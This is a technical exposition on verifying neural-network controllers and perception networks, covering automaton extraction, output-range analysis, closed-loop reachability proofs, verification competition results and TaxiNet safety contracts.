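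Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query tests one input sequence. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct, and returns a counterexample if it isn't.

Suppose a braking network receives either o (obstacle) or c (clear) in each frame, and brakes if the last two frames both showed an obstacle. L* first tests the empty sequence and the one-frame sequences o and c. The network doesn't brake after any of them, so L* proposes a one-state automaton that never brakes. The equivalence query returns the counterexample oo.

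The empty sequence and o had looked the same, but if another o follows, the network brakes only in the second case. L* therefore also records what happens after one more o:

| Sequence so far | Brakes now? | Brakes after one more o? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | no | A |
| c | no | no | A |
| o | no | yes | B |
| oc | no | no | A |
| oo | yes | yes | C |
| ooc | no | no | A |
| ooo | yes | yes | C |

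Sequences with the same answers belong to the same state. The row for o has a new pair of answers, so L* creates state B and tests oc and oo. The row for oo is also new, so L* creates state C and tests ooc and ooo. Both match existing states, so the table is complete. In the resulting automaton, o moves the car from A to B, then from B to C, and keeps it in C, while c returns it to A from any state. The car brakes in C. L* has found the correct rule by testing 11 different sequences.

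Suppose the network has a fault and releases the brakes after five obstacle frames in a row. The longest sequence that L* tested is oooo, so the fault would not change the table, and only an equivalence query could reveal it.

### Recurrent networks and their hidden errors

An equivalence query about a trained network probably can't be answered exactly. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, approximate the answer by comparing the automaton proposed by L* with a second one, which they build by dividing the network's internal vectors into regions. If the two automata conflict, they run the network on the sequences involved. This either gives L* a counterexample or shows that a region needs splitting. If the automata agree, the extraction stops, but both may still differ from the network.

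Extraction recovered the original language exactly from 36 of 54 networks trained on randomly generated ten-state automata and similar small ones. On a harder task, recognising balanced brackets, the automata extracted from two networks agreed with them on 99.98% of the training sequences. When random sampling supplied the counterexamples instead, agreement was 87.12% for one network and 94.19% for the other.

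The extraction also revealed errors that testing had missed. One bracket network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training sequences correctly, yet it accepted a sequence with unbalanced brackets. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no mistakes on 40,000 training and 2,000 test sequences. Weiss and colleagues found within seconds that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign.

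L* couldn't extract a useful automaton from the email network. After about three minutes it produced one with 134 states, but the automaton's accuracy on the training set was close to chance, and the next refinement ran out of time. L* doesn't tolerate noise, so a network with many irregular errors leads to a very large automaton. In that case, the counterexamples may be more useful to an engineer than the automaton.

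These networks classified text, but Carr, Jansen and Topcu extracted finite-state controllers from recurrent control policies for systems that can observe only part of their surroundings. They compress the network's memory into a small number of discrete values and combine the controller with a finite probabilistic model of the environment. A model checker then calculates the probability that the combination meets a temporal-logic requirement. If the probability is too low, they use the checker's diagnostic information to retrain the network or adjust the controller's memory.

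### Automata from recorded signals

L* needs a finite list of input symbols, but an aircraft's altitude and throttle are numerical signals. *Statistical Machine Learning for Automata-Based Modelling of Simulink Autopilot System* (Faghihi, 2026) uses decision trees to divide these signals into ranges such as low, medium and high. A learning algorithm then builds an automaton from the simplified recordings, without queries.

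The autopilot was a conventional simulation model, not a trained network, but the method needs only its recorded inputs and outputs. Compared with hand-chosen ranges, the automatic ranges reduced the number of states and transitions by 11.6% on average and improved accuracy by 18.5%. Faghihi then checked the autopilot's requirements on the learned automata, which only approximate the autopilot.

### Mining a model of the device and the patient

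An artificial pancreas measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and controls an insulin pump. A discrete automaton can represent the system's switches between control modes, but not the continuous changes in glucose and insulin within each mode. A hybrid automaton represents both by giving each mode its own differential equations and using conditions called guards to determine when the system changes mode.

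Lamrani, Banerjee and Gupta, in *Toward Operational Safety Verification Via Hybrid Automata Mining Using I/O Traces*, learn such a model from a device in use and compare it with the manufacturer's. Their glucose readings and meal records came from a collaboration with the Mayo Clinic. They had no measurements of the patient's insulin levels, so they simulated these for one patient with type 1 diabetes. The mining has five steps:

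1. Find abrupt changes in the recordings, which may be changes of mode. This gave 12 segments.
2. Group similar changes together, using the insulin rate before and after each change and the glucose and insulin levels over the next 30 minutes.
3. Work out how each mode sets the insulin rate.
4. Fit polynomial equations for the changes in glucose and insulin within each mode.
5. Find the guards from the glucose and insulin levels at which the mode changed.

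The result had three modes, as in the manufacturer's model: a basal rate of 5, a correction dose of 50, and a "braking" mode whose rate depends on glucose G. The mined equation for glucose was

dG/dt = −XG − 0.03G + 2.9

where X is the insulin concentration in the fluid between cells. This has the same form as the standard model that Lamrani and colleagues give for the patient. Since they simulated X, the match is better evidence that the algorithm can recover a known model than that the model fits a real patient.

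The formula for the braking mode, 0.5G + 44.75, is probably a misprint. At a glucose level of 100 mg/dl it gives 94.75, almost twice the correction dose. With a minus sign it would give 5.25, just above the basal rate. The formula is the same in the manufacturer's model and the mined one, so the error doesn't affect the comparison between them.

Lamrani and colleagues then ran a reachability analysis on each model. If the mined model's set of reachable states contains the manufacturer's set and avoids dangerous glucose levels, they consider the device safe. If it overlaps the dangerous levels by more than the mining error, they consider the device unsafe. If the result falls in between, they need more data. For the artificial pancreas, the two models' reachable sets were almost the same.

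Lamrani and colleagues mention a scenario with a clear safety violation in their abstract, but don't describe one in their evaluation. They propose measuring fidelity by comparing the mined model's predictions with new recordings, but report no measurements. The size of the mining error is therefore unknown, and the safety verdict depends on it.

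## Bounding a neural controller and proving the closed loop safe

If a network stays in control of a car, a safety proof needs a property of the network that holds for every input it may receive. Researchers use the weights to prove either a contract or a bound on a surrogate's error, then combine the result with a model of the car's motion.

### From weights to a contract

Most of the networks in this work use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a number a, the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(a, 0). It is either on, passing a through, or off, with output 0. Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear function. The difficulty is that a network with N units can have up to 2^N on/off patterns.

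Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, describe each unit to a solver with four inequalities. The variable z is the unit's output, and t is an extra variable that can only be 0 or 1:

z ≥ a
z ≤ a + Mt
z ≥ 0
z ≤ M(1 − t)

M is a constant at least as large as |a| for every value a can take. If t = 0, the first two inequalities force z = a, and the third requires a ≥ 0, so the unit is on. If t = 1, the last two force z = 0, and the first requires a ≤ 0, so the unit is off. With M = 10 and a = 3, for example, the solver has to choose t = 0, because t = 1 would require 0 ≥ 3.

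M has to be large enough, or the solver will exclude inputs that the network can receive. With M = 1 and a = 3, for example, neither value of t satisfies all four inequalities. Dutta and colleagues estimate M from the weights and the limits on the inputs.

The inequalities for all the units form a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving one can take exponential time, so Sherlock, the tool that Dutta and colleagues built, uses the solver as little as possible. It finds the highest output over a set of inputs as follows:

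1. Pick an input from the set and compute the network's output.
2. Climb from there. Every input has a region around it with the same on/off pattern, where the network is linear, so an ordinary linear program quickly finds the best point in that region. Repeat from the new point until the output stops rising.
3. Use the mixed-integer solver to check whether any input in the set gives an output at least δ higher than the best so far.
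4. If one does, return to step 2 from that input. If none does, the best output plus δ is a guaranteed upper bound.

Each return to step 2 raises the best output by at least δ, so the search must end. The bound is at most δ above the true maximum. The same procedure in reverse gives a lower bound. The two bounds give a contract that any input in the set produces an output in the range.

Dutta and colleagues applied this to a controller with hidden layers of 300 and 200 units, trained to imitate a conventional controller for a system with three state variables. Sherlock proved that the command stays between −2.68772 and 3.00263 when every state variable is within 0.5 of zero. Since δ was 0.001, the network must issue a command of at least 3.0016 for some state in this set. If the motor's rated limit were 3, the analysis would have found a fault that random testing might miss.

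Output ranges are useful for classifiers too. In one test, Dutta and colleagues let a block of 50 pixels vary in the corner of an image of a handwritten 5. The network's score for "5" never fell below 9.62, and no other digit's score exceeded 5.71, so changing those pixels could not change the label.

### Which networks are hard to analyse

| Network | Inputs | Units | Solved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
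| Random, 50% of weights non-zero | 2 | 20 | 100 of 100 | 0.47 s on average |
| Random, 5% of weights non-zero | 10 | 250 | 99 of 100 | 6.7 s on average |
| Random, 20% of weights non-zero | 10 | 250 | 8 of 100 | 355 s on average |
| Random, 50% of weights non-zero | 10 | 250 | 0 of 100 | – |
| Trained, one hidden layer | 2 | 1,000 | yes | 7 min 58 s |
| Trained, six hidden layers | 2 | 1,500 | yes | 9 min 48 s |

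Sherlock had a 20-minute limit for each random network, and the averages cover only the networks it solved. It solved a trained network with 1,500 units but none of the densest 250-unit random networks, so the number of units alone doesn't predict difficulty well. The trained networks had only two inputs, which probably made them easier.

Dutta and colleagues also report that Reluplex, the verifier mentioned in the comparison with VIPER's trees, failed to find a range within an hour for the four largest trained networks. Reluplex answers yes-or-no queries, so they had to narrow each range with repeated queries. Many of its failures on the random networks were errors in the prototype. The comparison shows that Sherlock is better at finding ranges, the task it was designed for.

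Newer verifiers avoid many of the 0-or-1 variables by first calculating limits on each unit's sum a. If a is always positive or always negative, the unit never switches and needs no such variable. If a ranges from −2 to 4, the verifier can enclose the unit's output between 0 and the line 2(a + 2)/3, which joins the true outputs at the two ends. These bounds are fast to compute but loose. At a = 0, they allow outputs up to 1.33 when the true output is 0. If the final bounds are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one with a unit on and one with it off, and recalculates the bounds for each.

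The amount of computation therefore depends heavily on how many units can switch. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems, Relusplitter, whose creators rewrite a network to have more switching units without changing the function it computes. This makes the same property harder to prove.

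Engineers can also shrink the network before analysing it. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) replaces it with a network that has fewer units and whose weights are intervals instead of single numbers. The smaller network's output range contains the original's, so any upper or lower bound on its output also holds for the original. The analysis takes less time, but the range is less precise.

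### Rules that link the command to the state

An output range doesn't record which command goes with which state. If we know only that the braking force lies between zero and full for gaps of 5 to 50 metres, a proof has to allow for a network that brakes fully at 50 metres and not at all at 5.

Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan addressed this in 2019 with the polynomial rules mentioned earlier as a rival to Verisig. The method follows the system from one control step to the next:

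1. Take the set of states that the system can be in when the controller next acts.
2. Run the network on sample states from this set, and fit a polynomial p to the resulting commands.
3. Compute an error bound ε such that the network's command is within ε of p for every state in the set.
4. In the equations of motion, replace the network with p plus an unknown error between −ε and ε. Compute a sound enclosure of the states that the system can enter before the next command.
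5. Repeat with the new set.

Only step 2 uses samples. A poor fit makes ε large, which may prevent a proof but can't produce a false one. If p is linear, the difference between the network and p is linear for each on/off pattern, so the ReLU encoding can bound it directly. A curved polynomial must first be enclosed between linear pieces, and the gap between them and the polynomial adds to ε. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as fast and efficient but restricted to ReLU networks.

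A smaller set also usually gives a smaller ε, because the network is close to a straight line or a gentle curve over it, which a simple polynomial fits well. Dividing a large set into small ones tightens each error bound, but the number of sets to analyse grows quickly.

The competition that Ladner and colleagues report on includes 60 problems of this type, proposed by Arjomandbigdeli and Bak. They concern a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. In each region of the state space, a linear rule Ax + b stands in for the network, with a lower margin L and an upper margin U for the error. The verifier has to prove that

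Ax + b + L ≤ u ≤ Ax + b + U

for the network's command u at every permitted input x. The network has 203,000 parameters but only four inputs: two for the aircraft's position and heading, and two for variations in what its camera sees.

### A loop worked by hand

Consider a system with one state variable x, whose next value is

x⁺ = x + 0.5u

Suppose that the extracted rule is u = −x, and that a verifier has proved |u + x| ≤ ε for every x with |x| ≤ 2. The network's command is then −x + e for some error e of at most ε in size, so

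x⁺ = x + 0.5(−x + e) = 0.5x + 0.5e

If x is within r of zero now, it will be within 0.5r + 0.5ε at the next step.

With ε = 0.1, the interval [−1, 1] shrinks to a radius of 0.55 after one step, 0.325 after two and 0.2125 after three. After k steps the radius is 0.1 + 0.9/2ᵏ, which approaches 0.1. The contract applies at every step because every interval lies within |x| ≤ 2. The first step is enough to prove that [−1, 1] is invariant, so a state that starts there never leaves.

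The output range would not have been enough. For states in [−1, 1], it only limits the command to between −1.1 and 1.1, so the proof would have to allow for x = 1 with u = 1.1. That gives x⁺ = 1.55, and the interval would grow at every step.

With ε = 1.2, the bound on |x| after one step from [−1, 1] is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the proof of invariance fails. The real system may still be safe. For example, a network that outputs −2.2x on this interval stays within 1.2 of −x and gives x⁺ = −0.1x, which shrinks the state faster than the rule does. The proof fails because it must cover every network that meets the contract, including one that outputs 0.2 at x = 1 and sends the state to 1.1.

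Engineers can divide the interval and fit a separate rule to each part, which may lower ε. They can also check whether the requirement allows a larger interval. With the same ε, [−1.2, 1.2] is invariant, because 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. If the requirement is |x| ≤ 1.5, the proof succeeds for every start in [−1.2, 1.2].

### When a proof about a surrogate covers the network

The hand proof allows for every error up to ε, so it holds for any controller that meets the contract, including the network. Applying it to the network requires an error bound that is valid at every point of the region and a proof that the system stays in the region.

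If engineers install the surrogate itself, as they can with an extracted decision tree, they don't need an error bound. In the example, installing the rule u = −x gives x⁺ = 0.5x exactly.

Statistical agreement supports a weaker claim. If engineers compare the rule with the network at 3,000 random states and never find an error above 0.1, the calculation used for recorded drives gives them 95% confidence that the error exceeds 0.1 on fewer than 0.1% of states drawn in the same way. But the controller steers the system into particular states, which may be unlike the random ones, and a large error at one of them can push the system into a region where the rule fits the network less well. Testing whole runs from random starting states avoids this mismatch, but it only bounds the proportion of runs that fail.

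Some verification tools also offer this weaker kind of evidence. SobolBox, which Ladner and colleagues include in their comparison, searches for a network's highest and lowest outputs by sampling and optimisation. Its developer describes a result that a property holds as high-confidence but unsound. NNV has a similar option for large networks, which uses conformal prediction to give a probabilistic guarantee.

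### Verifying temporal-logic requirements

An invariance proof shows that the system always stays in a safe set. Many requirements also include deadlines, such as reaching a goal between steps 75 and 100 while avoiding two obstacles. Hashemi and colleagues handle these requirements by turning the STL formula itself into a ReLU network.

This is possible because the robustness of an STL formula is built from minimums and maximums, which a ReLU can compute:

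max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)
min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

For a = 3 and b = 5, the first line gives 3 + 2 = 5. Hashemi and colleagues use an equivalent form with four ReLUs, based on the fact that the minimum of two numbers is half their sum minus half the distance between them.

A "globally" operator takes the minimum over many times, which the network computes by comparing values in pairs. In the braking car example, "gap ≥ 5" had robustness 25, 14.5, 7, 2.5 and 1 at the five times. The first layer of comparisons reduces these to 14.5, 2.5 and 1, the second to 2.5 and 1, and the third to 1. The number of layers grows only logarithmically with the number of time steps, but linearly with the size of the formula.

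To generate the values, Hashemi and colleagues chain together one copy of the controller and one copy of the plant model for each time step. (The plant is the physical process under control.) Each copy passes on the new state and all earlier ones, and the formula's network comes last. The combined network takes a starting state and returns the robustness of the run that follows. Checking the requirement then becomes output range analysis. If the lowest possible output is positive, every run from the given starting states satisfies the formula.

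The chain is a ReLU network only if the plant model is linear or is itself a ReLU network, so for most of their experiments Hashemi and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the plant, using a million or more transitions generated from the plant's equations. They then computed output ranges with an exact method, which splits the set of possible values whenever a unit can be on or off, and an approximate method, which encloses both cases in one larger set.

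| System and requirement | Method | Range of robustness | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables: reach a goal, avoid two regions, 100 steps | Exact | 0.0150 to 0.0161 | 1,167 s | Proved |
| Same | Approximate | −0.0319 to 0.0256 | 35 s | Inconclusive |
| Three variables: reach a goal, avoid two regions, 50 steps | Exact | 0.00576 to 0.00581 | 1,903 s | Proved |
| Same | Approximate | −0.0308 to 0.0136 | 43 s | Inconclusive |
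| Cruise control: recover the following distance | Exact | 15.9 to 38.5 | 260 s | Proved |
| Same | Approximate | 11.7 to 41.7 | 24 s | Proved |

The approximate method was 11 to 44 times as fast, but it succeeded only for the cruise control, where the system satisfied the requirement by a wide margin.

Under that requirement, whenever the gap to the car in front falls below a safe distance, it must exceed a slightly larger distance within three steps, or 0.3 seconds. The robustness of at least 15.9 suggests that the gap never fell that far. If it had, the gap would have needed to grow by almost 18 metres relative to the safe distance in 0.3 seconds to reach that robustness, which isn't plausible at these speeds. The requirement was therefore met because its condition never arose, and the proof provides little evidence of how well the controller restores a safe gap.

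To test longer formulas, Hashemi and colleagues made a simple system visit a series of regions, each within its own time window. The proof took 78 seconds for two regions, 1,955 seconds for three and 2,369 seconds for four. When they moved the last of the four windows one step later, the method rejected the controller, with a lowest robustness of −0.33.

Running times can also vary greatly between neighbouring sets of starting states. In another experiment, a linear system had to enter a series of ever smaller regions. Hashemi and colleagues divided the starting states into 25 squares and proved the requirement for each. The proof took 3,199 seconds for one square and 28 seconds for the one next to it, and all 25 took about 4.3 hours.

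For networks with smooth units instead of ReLUs, they turn sampling into a proof by computing a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the robustness can change as the starting state moves. Suppose the robustness is at least 0.2 at every corner of a box and can't change by more than 1 per unit of distance. If the box's diagonal is shorter than 0.2, the robustness must be positive throughout the box. Boxes that fail this test are divided into smaller ones.

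On a small example, none of the first four boxes passed. After they were divided into 16, eight passed, and dividing the other eight once more completed the proof in 90 seconds. For a one-second quadrotor flight of 20 steps, most of the 64 boxes took about 40 minutes each. For plants described by general nonlinear equations, the computed limits on the rate of change were too loose to give any conclusive results.

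### What the tools could prove in 2025 and 2026

Two yearly competitions compare the tools. VNN-COMP covers networks on their own, without a plant. The neural-control category of ARCH-COMP covers closed loops.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven tools completed the evaluation, on 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 30 sets of problems and 3,618 individual problems. α,β-CROWN, which combines fast linear bounds with the splitting described above, won in both years. The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

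The networks in the 2026 round ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is an image classifier, and some of the problems set for it change only one pixel, so its size is a poor guide to what the tools could prove for a controller. ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, is more relevant to control engineers. Each network has 300 units and five inputs. Their first verification took from seconds to days per property, and some attempts never finished, whereas the organisers now allow 116 seconds.

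Even the winner, α,β-CROWN, failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. Its failure rate on one of the six classifiers was 14.33%.

Some problems in VNN-COMP encode the closed loop as a single network. In the "cersyve" set, this network contains the controller, the equations of motion and a learned safety certificate, a function that marks a set of states as safe. The verifier must prove that every state in the set meets the safety constraint and that the system never leaves the set. This is the same reasoning as in the hand-worked loop, where checking one step was enough to guarantee safety for unlimited time. The systems have two to six state variables.

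ARCH-COMP instead asks what happens over a fixed period of up to 40 seconds. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 systems. The table gives results for three of the tools on some of these systems:

| System | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, safe distance for 5 s | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
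| Robot navigation, ordinary training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | No proof |
| Robot navigation, robust training | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 58 min | No proof |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | No proof | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 14 min |
| Airplane | Violation, 6.8 s | Violation, 6.1 s | Violation, 1.9 s |
| Spacecraft docking | No proof | Not reported | No proof |

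The cruise-control problem resembles the braking-car problem. The car in front suddenly slows down, and a network with five layers of 20 units has to keep the car behind at a safe distance. All the tools proved within a few seconds that it does.

The two rows for robot navigation differ only in how the controller was trained. The robust version was trained on sets of possible states instead of single states, which made CORA's proof about 180 times as fast. The choice of training method can therefore make a controller much easier to verify.

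When a tool could not prove safety for the full set of starting states, it could sometimes do so for a smaller set. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor safe after narrowing the range of each of its six uncertain variables by a factor of 100, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. CORA proved that a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, but only after reducing the range of each of the four variables to 40%, or about 2.6% of the volume. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that so many control steps make the enclosures looser. They attribute the failure to prove spacecraft docking safe to the requirement, a speed limit that rises with distance and is nonlinear in the individual position and velocity variables.

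Progress has slowed on these problems. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) described speed-ups of up to ten times over the previous year. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), which covered five tools, found only slight improvements in running time. In 2026 the same 12 problems gave nearly the same set of results as in 2025, although JuliaReach became two to four times as fast on several. The controllers are still small, with at most about 1,000 units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs.

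One reason is that the number of boxes needed to cover the starting states grows exponentially with the number of state variables. CROWN-Reach had to split the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 boxes. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to reduce the work by also computing backwards, from a target set to the states that lead to it, and reports that combining the two directions improves performance.

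### Assumptions outside the proof

Every proof in this section concerns a model of the plant. Hashemi and colleagues replace the equations of motion with a trained network, which is a second surrogate. As with a surrogate for the controller, the proof covers only the surrogate unless its error is bounded. Their two-variable system met its requirement by 0.015, so an error of about that size in the predicted state could change whether the system meets it. Even exact equations may contain a wrong value for friction or mass, which engineers can detect only by comparing the model with the real system in operation.

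The result can also depend on how time is modeled. In the single-pendulum problem, the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved it safe. The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, and under that model the same network violates the requirement. (For a second problem, attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list a violation for immrax in their table but report a proof in the text.) Hashemi and colleagues check only the states at each step, so their proofs don't cover the motion between steps.

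People are another source of uncertainty. In one ARCH-COMP problem, networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may choose among several accelerations. The requirement covers every choice, but the tools analysed only fixed strategies. For an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft avoids the other one if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. They found a violation if the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the two aircraft closest together.

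Proofs usually treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round their results. Before 2026, VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small amount. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. Under the new rules, the input must satisfy the limits exactly. A counterexample whose output misses by up to 0.0001 still earns full points, but it no longer counts against a tool that proved the property. Results very close to the limit can still depend on the software that runs the network, so a proof is safer if it leaves a comfortable margin.

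The verifier may also have bugs. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. To catch such errors, researchers have contributed problems with known answers, including some with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

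The controllers in ARCH-COMP receive the system's state directly, as a few exact numbers. A car that uses a camera image to estimate its distance doesn't, so its safety proof also needs a contract for the network that interprets the image.

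## Contracts for perception networks

An aircraft that steers by camera needs a contract such as "for every image taken two metres to the left of the centreline, the network's estimate lies between one and three metres to the left". The guarantee about the estimate is an ordinary inequality, but the assumption about the image would have to define, as a formula over pixels, every image that a camera could take from that spot, in any light and with any shadow, puddle or tyre mark. Nobody knows how to write such a formula. The size of the input adds to the difficulty, since a small colour image of 360 × 200 pixels contains 216,000 numbers, whereas the controllers in the ARCH-COMP competition receive at most 12.

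TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network for guiding aircraft along taxiways, works on images of that size. It has 24 layers and outputs the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its angle to the centreline in degrees. A conventional controller converts these into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it. Both requirements are defined in terms of distance and angle rather than pixels, so researchers have looked for contracts that avoid pixels too.

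### Replacing the camera with measured errors

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) treat the camera and the network as one unit that receives the aircraft's true position and returns an estimate, which is sometimes wrong. To measure the errors, they ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions. They divided the taxiway into five bands and the heading into three ranges, then tabulated the percentage of images in each band and each range that led to each estimate.

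| True position | Images | Far left | Left | Centre | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25.4 | 36.4 | 38.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 2,693 | 0.4 | 36.8 | 62.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Centre | 4,084 | 0 | 1.0 | 84.2 | 14.8 | 0 |
| Right | 3,304 | 0 | 0.1 | 33.9 | 65.8 | 0.2 |
| Far right | 629 | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 40.4 | 35.6 |

| True heading | Images | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
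| Left | 2,101 | 95.7 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4 | 67.5 | 2.1 |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7 | 37.7 | 51.6 |

TaxiNet classified the aircraft as being on the wrong side of the centreline in only 8 images, but it often classified an aircraft near the edge as being in the centre. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that it performs best when the aircraft is on the centreline because most of its training images were taken there. They think the camera's position may explain why it recognises a left heading better than a right one.

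These percentages become the probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right, and each move shifts the aircraft by at most one band. The probabilistic model checker PRISM then adds up, for each of the two requirements, the probabilities of all sequences that end in a violation.

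Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline, heading straight. Nearly all of its risk of leaving the taxiway over the next three moves comes from one sequence:

1. The controller turns right, with probability 26.6%, usually because TaxiNet reports a left heading. The aircraft is now right of centre and heading right.
2. The controller goes straight instead of turning back, with probability 19.9%. This happens, for example, when TaxiNet reports that the aircraft is in the centre and heading straight. The aircraft is now far right.
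3. The controller goes straight again, with probability 17.2%, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

Multiplying the three gives 0.91%. Breaking the heading limit is more likely, at about 1.7% over the same three moves, mostly because the controller can turn right twice in a row. Working the published model forward for 29 moves gives a probability of about 21% that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The model is more useful for comparing two versions of the network, or for finding the errors that matter most, than for forecasting what a real aircraft will do, because five bands and three commands are too coarse for that. Here, the errors that matter most are the ones that let the aircraft turn or drift too far to the right.

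The percentages are estimates. The 84.2% for the centre band comes from 4,084 images and has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point at 95% confidence. The 25.4% for the far-left band comes from only 398 images, so its margin is about 4 points. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to account for this uncertainty in the result. FACT derives an algebraic expression for the probability of a violation, with the transition probabilities as unknowns. It then finds the lowest and highest values of the expression when each unknown stays within its confidence interval.

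They plotted the resulting intervals at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, but only for three moves, because FACT could not finish a longer analysis within two hours. PRISM, which uses single values instead of intervals, analysed 29 moves in under 0.1 seconds. The three-move analysis also leaves out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but the true rate of that error could be as high as about 0.14%. In a test over two moves, including such errors barely changed the intervals.

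The intervals account for the limited number of test images, but the analysis assumes that those images are representative and that their distribution stays fixed. It also treats each error as independent of the one before. On a real taxiway, a shadow that causes a wrong estimate in one image will probably be in the next image too. The drift to the right requires three wrong estimates in a row, so persistent errors could make it much more likely than the model predicts.

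### Deriving what the network must guarantee

An alternative is to leave the network out and calculate which estimates would keep the aircraft safe. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, do this for TaxiNet with three bands and three headings. The method has four steps:

1. Check the controller with perfect estimates. It never violates either requirement, so any later violation must come from a wrong estimate.
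2. Allow the network to return any estimate at any time, and find every situation in which the aircraft then breaks a requirement.
3. Work backwards from these violations to the estimates that made them unavoidable, and forbid those estimates.
4. Collect everything that remains allowed into a state machine.

The result is the weakest assumption. Any network that meets it keeps the aircraft safe in the model, and any network that doesn't meet it can cause a violation. On this grid the aircraft can reach seven situations, and the assumption for each depends only on the command that the estimate produces:

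| True situation | Estimates that the network may return |
|---|---|
| Centre, heading straight | Any |
| Centre, heading left | Any that doesn't cause a left turn |
| Centre, heading right | Any that doesn't cause a right turn |
| Left, heading straight | Any that doesn't cause a left turn |
| Right, heading straight | Any that doesn't cause a right turn |
| Left, heading left | Only those that cause a right turn |
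| Right, heading right | Only those that cause a left turn |

The last row can also be written in metres and degrees. If the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right and heading more than 11.66 degrees to the right, the estimate must be one of these:

- within 2.7 metres of the centreline, heading more than 11.66 degrees to the right
- between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right, heading within about 11.7 degrees of straight
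- between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right, heading more than 11.66 degrees to the right.

Only the last of these is correct, but the other two are harmless because they also make the controller turn left. Two situations with the same accuracy can therefore carry very different risks. According to TaxiNet's measured error rates on this grid, its estimate is exactly right about 31% of the time both when the aircraft is on the right and heading right and in the mirror-image situation on the left. But it meets the contract about 74% of the time on the right and 97% on the left.

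Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that the whole system is safe if the camera and network together always meet these contracts. They don't prove that TaxiNet meets the contracts, which would again require a description of every possible image, and its error rates show that it doesn't meet them. Engineers can use the contracts to test the network, or to train it to avoid only the errors that matter for safety. The industrial partner is using them to work out requirements for its networks.

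The assumption can also serve as a monitor. The aircraft doesn't know its true position, so Păsăreanu and colleagues derive a second version that refers only to the sequence of estimates. It has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 bands instead of three, the monitor has 301 states and takes 82 seconds to derive. PRISM confirmed that the model with the monitor never violates either requirement. However, the monitor aborts the run when it detects a forbidden estimate, and the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though much more slowly for a more accurate network.

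The monitor can guarantee safety even though the estimates it uses are often wrong, because the model has a known starting position and no randomness in the aircraft's motion. The estimates determine the commands, and the commands determine the aircraft's true position. The monitor's size fits this explanation, since it has exactly one state for each situation the aircraft can reach. In effect, it tracks the aircraft's position by dead reckoning, calculating it from past commands. Wind or a slippery surface could make that calculation wrong, and the guarantee would then no longer hold.

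### Rules over neurons

A contract can also refer to the network's own neurons instead of pixels. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, start from the observation that much of a network's logic lies in which neurons are on and which are off. Their method, Prophecy, looks for a pattern σ of active and inactive neurons that implies a chosen property P of the output:

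for every input x, σ(x) ⇒ P(F(x))

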